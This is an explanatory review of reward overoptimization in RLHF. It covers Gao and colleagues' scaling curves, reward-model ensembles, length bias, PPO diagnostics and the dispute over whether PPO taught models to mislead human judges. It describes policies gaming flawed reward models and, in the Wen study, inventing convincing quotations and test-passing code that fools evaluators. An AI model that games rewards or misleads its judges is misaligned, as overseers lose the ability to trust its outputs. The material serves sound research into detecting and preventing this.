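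One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it ranked a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which had a true reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

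### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. True reward rises more steeply when a is larger and starts to fall sooner when b is larger. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart.

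The peak for PPO is where the slope is zero:

$$a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, d\* is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the true reward there is about 1.8. The gain is gone again at about 148 nats. The peak is broad, so stopping at 10 nats or at 40 would lose only 5% to 7% of it. But its position is very sensitive to b:

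| b (with a = 1) | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be several times too large or too small for another.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. They kept it because one finite-slope alternative extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

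### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher true reward and less overoptimization. For PPO, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. This corresponds to moving down the rows of the table above.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. A reward model that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later addressed this gap with their result on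 slow logarithmic growth.

Fresh data could also come in during training, with a new reward model for each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, k stages that each cover d/k give

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

This formula multiplies the highest achievable true reward by k, which cannot hold for large k. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of stages, and they did not test it.

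Policy size seemed to have little effect on reward hacking. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. The comparison included only these two sizes, so it could have missed a trend across a wider range.

Validation loss may not reliably identify a robust reward model before policy training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their mix of size and data. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

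*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models that judge which of two stories is better as proxies, and a larger judge with 32 billion parameters as the gold model. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly. But when each judge supplied preferences for training a policy, the direct judges led to a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961 points on the gold model's Elo scale (a rating system from chess), while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower peaks. The policies were trained with an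 online form of DPO, so PPO did not cause the drop.

### PPO against best-of-n

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement in true reward, and the later fall in true reward also came at a larger KL divergence. Best-of-n selects from answers that the original model produced, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. PPO builds each update on the last one, and without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

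Some of the extra distance is not optimization, because a policy can change its wording in ways that add KL divergence without affecting either reward model's score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much two different methods have optimized. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaked higher.

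This comparison helps identify the cause of overoptimization. Best-of-n has no value model, clipping or learning rate, and it does not change the network, yet it still overoptimized, so a flawed reward is enough to produce the pattern. PPO's higher peak also counts against the idea that PPO is unusually prone to exploiting a reward. However, a PPO run can go well past a distance of 20 nats, which best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples per prompt to reach.

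### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty coefficient β. Penalised and unpenalised runs had the same true reward at a given KL divergence, which suggests that the penalty did not steer the policy towards better answers. A larger β only made a run settle at a lower divergence, which had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run early.

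The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence, as the theory predicts. But it did not measurably raise the true reward, so the gap between the two widened. The team therefore set β to 0 in all its other PPO runs.

Even a penalty that only slows optimisation has some use. With a suitable β, a run settles near the peak of true reward, whereas an unpenalised run goes past it unless someone intervenes. But choosing β, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where true reward peaks, which is expensive to find out without a gold model.

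Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting policy, at least in a well-tuned implementation. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. A different learning rate or clip range could change how the limit and the penalty interact, but their experiment did not vary these settings.

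Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also likens the effect of its penalty in a DPO variant to early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, resetting the reference model improved true reward, at least with the GRPO variant used there.

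### Combining several reward models

If the flaws are in the reward, changing the reward should help even when PPO stays the same. Coste and colleagues tested this with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human labelers disagree.

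They combined five reward models into an ensemble in three ways. One takes the mean score, another takes the lowest, and a third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y)=\text{mean}_i\,r_i(x,y)-w\,\text{variance}_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose four models score an exploit at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score an honest answer at 1.5. The honest answer gets 1.5 under all three methods. The exploit gets 2 under the mean, 1 under the lowest score, and 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 under the third method with w = 0.5, where 4 is the variance of its scores. The exploit therefore wins only under the mean.

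Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with about 30% more true reward than single models, and about 75% more with noisy labels. The lowest-score and disagreement methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Sampling and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, so best-of-n at this scale is useful for research but not as a low-compute substitute for PPO.

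Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it required β = 0.2, and the final policy was considerably worse. When the labels were noisy, the gold model scored answers from the disagreement method higher than those from single reward models 63% of the time. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

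This also bears on PPO's reputation for sensitivity. Part of what looks like a delicate choice of β comes from the reward model, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, demonstrate more fully. The team, at Google, used real human preferences and ran PPO for the same number of steps at each β. A separate reward model, larger than any of the proxies and trained on the same kind of data, measured the result. These are its average scores for a dialogue assistant:

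| β | One 220M reward model | Five 220M models, different fine-tuning seeds | Five 220M models, different pretraining seeds | One 770M model | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

The choice of reward model hardly matters at β = 0.3, because the policy stays too close to its starting point to exploit the reward model, but it matters a great deal at β = 0.025. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.025 reduces the policy's score by 1.78 points with the single small reward model but raises it by 0.73 with the 3-billion-parameter one.

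In the table, one 770-million-parameter model at its best β did better than an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, which have 1.1 billion parameters in total. A larger pretrained model, where one is available, may therefore be a better use of memory than an ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with their largest proxies, so larger models and ensembles can be combined.

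### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

The cautious rules are no better than averaging at removing a shared bias. In the example above, an exploit that all five models scored at 6 would rank first under all three rules.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much ensemble members differ. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 16 only 57% of the time, and two from different pretraining runs did so 40% of the time. Building an ensemble by changing only the fine-tuning seed takes less compute than pretraining each member separately, but it leaves the members with many of the same errors. These shared errors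 explain the gap between the two ensemble columns in the table at low β.

Even pretraining the ensemble members differently did not remove the most visible exploits. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists, but after PPO training with the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left less room for factual errors. All members of the ensembles gave these changes higher scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from their training data, where optimization takes the policy.

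Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, partly because the experiments were designed differently. Coste and colleagues labeled their data with a gold model and added noise by flipping labels at random. Random flips tend to cause different errors in reward models trained with different seeds. Human preferences, however, contain regularities, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model learns and may exaggerate.

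### Cheaper ensembles and UMM-RM

Ensembles require extra computation because each member must be trained separately and must score every rollout. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one network three output layers, so that the members share nearly all of their computation. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, true reward again rose and then fell during PPO, and the shared network reached about the same true reward as three separate models. It needed one pass over the training data, while each separate model had three. Because the members share most of a network, they presumably also share errors.

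Fu and Xue (2026) go further with *UMM-RM*, a method first released in December 2025 that produces a single ordinary reward model. They copy the network's feed-forward layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven also do so. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' weights into one set, with the always-active expert making up 75% of the average, so the final model is the same size as the original.

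| Method (TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters) | Training time | Time to score a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| UMM-RM | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

In PPO runs with β = 0.01, true reward rose early and then collapsed under the ordinary reward model. With UMM-RM it peaked higher and ended much higher, though it still declined after its peak. GPT-4.1 nano judged the best UMM-RM policy better than the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 36.4% of comparisons and worse in 21.3%, with ties in the rest. Against the ensemble that takes the mean, the best UMM-RM policy won by only 22.0% to 17.6%, and a version of UMM-RM with fewer active experts lost.

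UMM-RM clearly reduces scoring time, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline. In a separate accuracy test on helpfulness, the TinyLlama version of that baseline picked the human-preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the best UMM-RM reached 57.6%. The method also adds a hyperparameter, the weight given to the always-active expert. When Fu and Xue set it to 10% instead of 75%, proxy reward rose late in training while true reward fell.

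### A gold model is not a person

Gao and colleagues study the gap between a proxy and its gold model, but their design cannot measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Labelers sometimes choose answers that only look good, and a gold model trained on their choices will reward such answers too. A policy can therefore raise the "true" reward in these experiments and still get worse by human judgment. The gold model is also a neural network much like its proxies, so its preferences may be easier to imitate than human ones.

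"Gold" also refers to two different designs. In the experiments of Gao and Coste, the gold model labels the data, so its score is the true reward by construction. Eisenstein, Fu and Xue instead train a larger model on the same preferences as the proxies and use it only for evaluation, so it can make the same mistakes as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, than when it was their own evaluator. Results from this second design may therefore understate the problem.

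The general pattern is nonetheless well supported. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with different models and data, and Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a question-answering task. But the exact position of the peak may not carry over to human judgment.

### One configuration of PPO

These experiments provide much less evidence about PPO itself, because Gao and colleagues changed the reward model, the policy and β but kept essentially one configuration of PPO. In most of their runs β was 0, so a policy that exactly maximised the objective would have produced only the answers that the proxy scores highest. The curves show what happened as this PPO configuration moved the policy towards that extreme. They do not show whether other PPO settings, or another algorithm with the same objective, would have led to a higher peak or a slower decline.

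Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, did the opposite, keeping the optimizer and changing the objective. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for less predictable answers, which does not depend on the starting policy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with the KL penalty works well, policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters quickly overoptimized with the bonus. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy quickly overoptimized even at one-twentieth of that rate, and failed to beat the model it started from. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, and the results come from single runs.

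The objective clearly mattered here, although the penalty may again have worked by slowing the policy's movement, since the 6.9-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its reference model when the penalty was on. The learning rate also mattered. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter policy trained stably and improved, and it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. In that case, a smaller step size was enough to prevent overoptimization over the length of the run without any penalty in the objective.

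## What reward hacking looks like in PPO training runs

An ordinary training run has no gold model to score every answer, so the people in charge have to recognise reward hacking from the reward curve, a few other statistics and the answers they have time to read.

### OpenAI's early cases

Some reward hacking is obvious from the policy's output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One test used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward, so text scored well if it resembled a positive review. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued passages from novels with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

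The problem with the summaries was harder to spot. After training on 60,000 human labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but they liked even better the summaries that repeated the first three sentences of the source.

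Ziegler and colleagues had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. Copying also made the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of the copying model's 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The reward model had apparently learned what the labelers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted, and a better optimizer would not have closed that gap. When picking one of four summaries, a researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

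In another run, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish. Here the error had reversed the KL penalty as well, so the policy learned to write low-rated text while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. This was not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the bug rewarded low-rated text directly and the policy exploited no flaw in the reward model. A check for gibberish would have missed the failure because the output was fluent.

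Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models. They trained the labelers more closely, and labelers and researchers now agreed on 77% of pairs. They also deliberately over-optimized against an early reward model, training policies with a range of KL coefficients and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell increasingly below the reward model's prediction, until the two were anti-correlated. The true reward here came from people, so the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues later measured is not just a product of using one network to judge another.

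One of these policies had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Its summaries of posts about a work password, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend who still talks to an ex reuse the same wording, including "stubbornly", "negatively effecting" and a closing "pls halp". Over a summary of about 50 tokens, 250 nats is 5 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token about 150 times as likely as the original model did.

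Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The reward model presumably still responded to content, but it also gave high scores to a few odd phrases that labelers had never had reason to reject. They also found overoptimization without PPO. When they used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

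### Why loss and reward can look healthy

In the PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, loss and reward looked healthy, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The policy had 7 billion parameters and trained on Chinese prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Practitioners have to catch failures more like this one than like summaries ending in "pls halp", which are obviously wrong without any statistics.

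The reward curve does not reveal reward hacking because it plots the score that the policy is exploiting. The policy loss does not reveal it either, because it depends on advantages, which measure how an answer compares with the value model's expectation, not the answer's absolute quality. On the first step of a round, when every ratio is 1, the clipped objective equals the average advantage, which many implementations shift to zero. The value model's loss can even improve during reward hacking, because the scores of stereotyped answers are easy to predict.

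The reward model's validation accuracy was also a poor guide to how PPO training would go. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy after 200 training steps was about the same as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO runs that started from the 200-step model went badly. They also looked at the pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from human preferences. In Chinese, the model favoured longer answers that contained invented facts. For example, when the question was about the gymnast Zou Kai, it gave a much higher score to a long, false biography than to a short, correct one. In English, it gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information.

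### Length, perplexity and KL divergence

Zheng and colleagues compared good runs with bad ones to find better warning signs. They identified answer length, perplexity, and KL divergence from the SFT model. In the bad runs, answers became uniformly longer and their perplexity fell, while the policy drifted into producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token of a text. For an answer of T tokens,

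$$\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages, so the policy's perplexity on its own answers tends to fall in any run where the policy learns something. It falls sharply when the policy settles on a template, because after the first few words the rest is nearly certain.

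KL divergence rises for two reasons. The policy may become more certain about text that the reference model also finds ordinary, or it may write text that the reference model finds strange. Both appear in the estimate of KL divergence from a single answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=T\,\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi}(y)}$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model have equal perplexity, so the KL estimate is zero. Suppose both perplexities are 3 and answers have 200 tokens. If the policy's perplexity falls to 2 while the reference model's stays at 3, the estimate is 81 nats. If answers also grow to 300 tokens, it is 122 nats, although the change per token is the same. If answers stay at 200 tokens but become so odd that the reference model's perplexity doubles to 6 while the policy's is 2, the estimate is 220 nats.

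Answer length, the policy's perplexity and KL divergence are not independent, since longer answers and lower perplexity each raise the KL divergence on their own. Recording the reference model's perplexity on the same answers would help distinguish gibberish, which raises it, from fluent but stereotyped answers, which may leave it unchanged.

Answer length has no such arithmetic reason to grow. If anything, the KL penalty discourages longer answers, because each extra token usually adds to it. Growth in length therefore suggests that something in the reward outweighs the penalty, and an obvious candidate is the reward model's tendency to give high scores to long, false biographies.

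Zheng and colleagues also saw the distribution of rewards move away from the original as training continued and develop a long tail, which the average reward doesn't show. This looks like the heavy tails of catastrophic Goodhart, but that theory concerns the scores of answers from the reference model, and these answers came from a policy that had already trained on the reward.

None of these statistics comes with a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen value. Zheng and colleagues found only a weak square-root relation between reward and KL divergence in their smaller models. They chose the three statistics by looking back at runs they already knew to be good or bad, so the rate of false alarms in new runs is unknown.

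### How much of the gain is length

By 2023, researchers had often seen language models give longer answers after RLHF, and many attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD).

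They sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. If PPO only moved answers from the 100-token bucket to the 200-token bucket, and the average reward in each bucket stayed the same, the whole gain would be attributed to length. Any gain within a bucket must come from something else.

They then dropped the reward model and ran PPO with a reward for length alone:

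$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens received a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens received 1. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. Language models simulating human annotators judged the results.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
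| Average tokens after PPO with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: the same without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. This estimate is somewhat uncertain, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held answers from both models. In a run with a higher β, which kept the lengths closer together, still only 15% of the gain was not due to length. On Stack, answers were already near the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add less reward.

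The win rates are more surprising, because a reward that ignores content did as well as a learned reward model. A judge's bias toward long answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly to the ordinary ones, while the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging padding and repetition, which are unlikely under the SFT model, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate on all three datasets, though by only one point on Stack. But on the other two it also made the answers much longer, and stopping the unpenalised runs earlier might have worked as well as the penalty, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

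Singhal and colleagues tried to stop the growth in answer length by changing PPO. They tripled β, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and excluded long answers from the updates. Some of these changes shortened the answers considerably. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judge rated the answers about equal to those of standard PPO. But in every run where the reward rose, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's. In several settings, the length penalty and the exclusion of long answers prevented the reward from rising at all.

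They concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem. Its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, although the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. When they balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which showed that the original model had learned very little apart from length.

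A longer answer may be better because it contains more information. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was also biased toward length. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the better version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. But after they controlled for length, people still preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, a drop of only about 5 points, so most of the gain did not come from length.

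### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

Anyone who reads a model's outputs can see long answers and gibberish. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the more worrying result that PPO made wrong answers harder for people to detect.

In their first task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one trained on preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two simplest of the available tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge its output on 250 questions per dataset. The readers could see the passage and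 had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Human error rate before → after PPO | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

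People approved of the answers more often after PPO, but correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on each one after PPO and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain it either. The trained policy invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments consistently supported one answer, while the earlier model's sometimes drifted to the other. One of the trained policy's programs passed every test the human judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the judge caught its error.

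Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the flawed rewards. Because this control changed the reward but kept PPO, it is good evidence that their PPO code worked and that the flawed rewards caused the damage. It does not show whether those rewards resembled the ones in ordinary RLHF, as the paper claimed.

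### An audit of the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the models in the earlier study did not learn to mislead humans. They first reran the question task with the general reward model. As in the original study, proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before PPO, the published model answered B in 88.5% of cases.

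The cause was in the code, which cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. Because the policy usually lacked the information to determine the right answer and the reward model could not check it, there was little left to reward except persuasive writing.

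An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without a passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received a shortened one, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. This required replacing Llama 2, which has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and made other small changes.

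| Model and prompts | Passages | Accuracy during PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| Revised | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Stayed near chance |
| Revised | Complete for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |

With full passages, PPO taught the policy to answer correctly, the opposite of the original result. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking in the original runs entirely to the missing information. But in the second row, where the information was still missing, hacking by their own definition (proxy reward up, accuracy down) had already vanished, so the new model or the small fixes must have mattered too. Running Llama 2 on complete passages could separate these causes, but most of the passages are too long for it. If stalled quality also counts as reward hacking, a policy that gains proxy reward while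 its accuracy stays near chance is still hacking.

The audit covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Each run with full passages took eight A100 GPUs about three days, on a tight academic budget. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues only inspected the setup. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on programs may have favoured the dense style that the human judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can create incentives to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

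The original team replied that truncation is common in popular training libraries, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may face the same limits. They said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check every answer against a long text. They still say the deception was unintended, though they call intention a matter of degree.

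This reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. People do often judge answers they can't check, but no reward can teach a policy to answer from a text that isn't in its input. The human error rates still measure how those particular models affected those judges, but the audit undermines the generalization to RLHF. For about a year, a setup in which honest success was mostly impossible was mistaken for the standard method, and the reward curve, the accuracy figures and a careful human study were all consistent with that interpretation.

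### Symptoms without a controlled change

If a run ends with long, repetitive answers, low perplexity and a KL divergence of 100 nats, the reward model may overrate length, β may be too low to hold the policy back, or the learning rate may have been so high that the policy overshot a good region early on. Given the Wen audit, missing input is a fourth possible cause. The curves are consistent with all four, and reading more of the answers won't show which one is responsible.

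Some of these teams changed one thing at a time, and each found that the reward mattered. Wen and colleagues replaced a flawed reward with the true one, and Singhal and colleagues replaced a learned reward with one that measured only length. But apart from Stiennon and colleagues, who also tried best-of-n, none of these teams tested the same reward with a second optimizer, so we can't tell from these runs whether PPO exploits a flawed reward more readily than other methods. We also can't tell how common the problem is, because researchers write up the runs where they notice something strange.

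Zheng and colleagues varied many of PPO's settings. Early in training, answer length and perplexity shifted in much the same way under every variant, which they took as a possible sign of bias in the reward model. Later in training the variants diverged, and some stayed stable far longer than others.

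## What tuning studies found about PPO's settings

The variants that Zheng and colleagues compared differed mostly in details that research papers tend to leave out, such as how the code rescales a reward before using it. Researchers outside language modelling had already noticed that such details matter a lot. According to Zheng and colleagues, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the improvement usually credited to PPO may come from small additions in the code and not from the core algorithm. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared many such design choices and found that the policy's starting weights strongly affected its performance. Two PPO programs with the same clip range and learning rate can therefore behave quite differently.

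### Details in the code

Zheng and colleagues retested many of these additions on their Chinese chat model. They sampled 128 answers per batch, trained on 32 at a time and set the policy's learning rate to 5×10⁻⁷. They judged most variants by their curves for reward, KL divergence, perplexity and answer length, and stopped a run once they had seen enough to compare it. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final answers.

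Some lessons from older research did not carry over. Dividing the rewards by a running measure of their spread, which Engstrom and colleagues had found useful, barely changed the training curves. Clipping the rewards, which earlier researchers had considered useless or even harmful in some cases, kept training stable for a while. Capping the overall size of the gradient made no clear difference. The starting weights still mattered a great deal. When PPO started from the pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, the policy lost much of its ability to write coherent language.

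Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details of their summarisation code, some of which can spoil a PPO run without producing an error message. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A token might have a probability of 0.20 when the policy samples it and 0.25 on a second pass through the same weights, because different parts are switched off. The ratio is then 1.25, which is outside the usual clip range, so clipping can block a useful update because of noise. The KL penalty also becomes unreliable, because it too compares token probabilities. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off at every stage.

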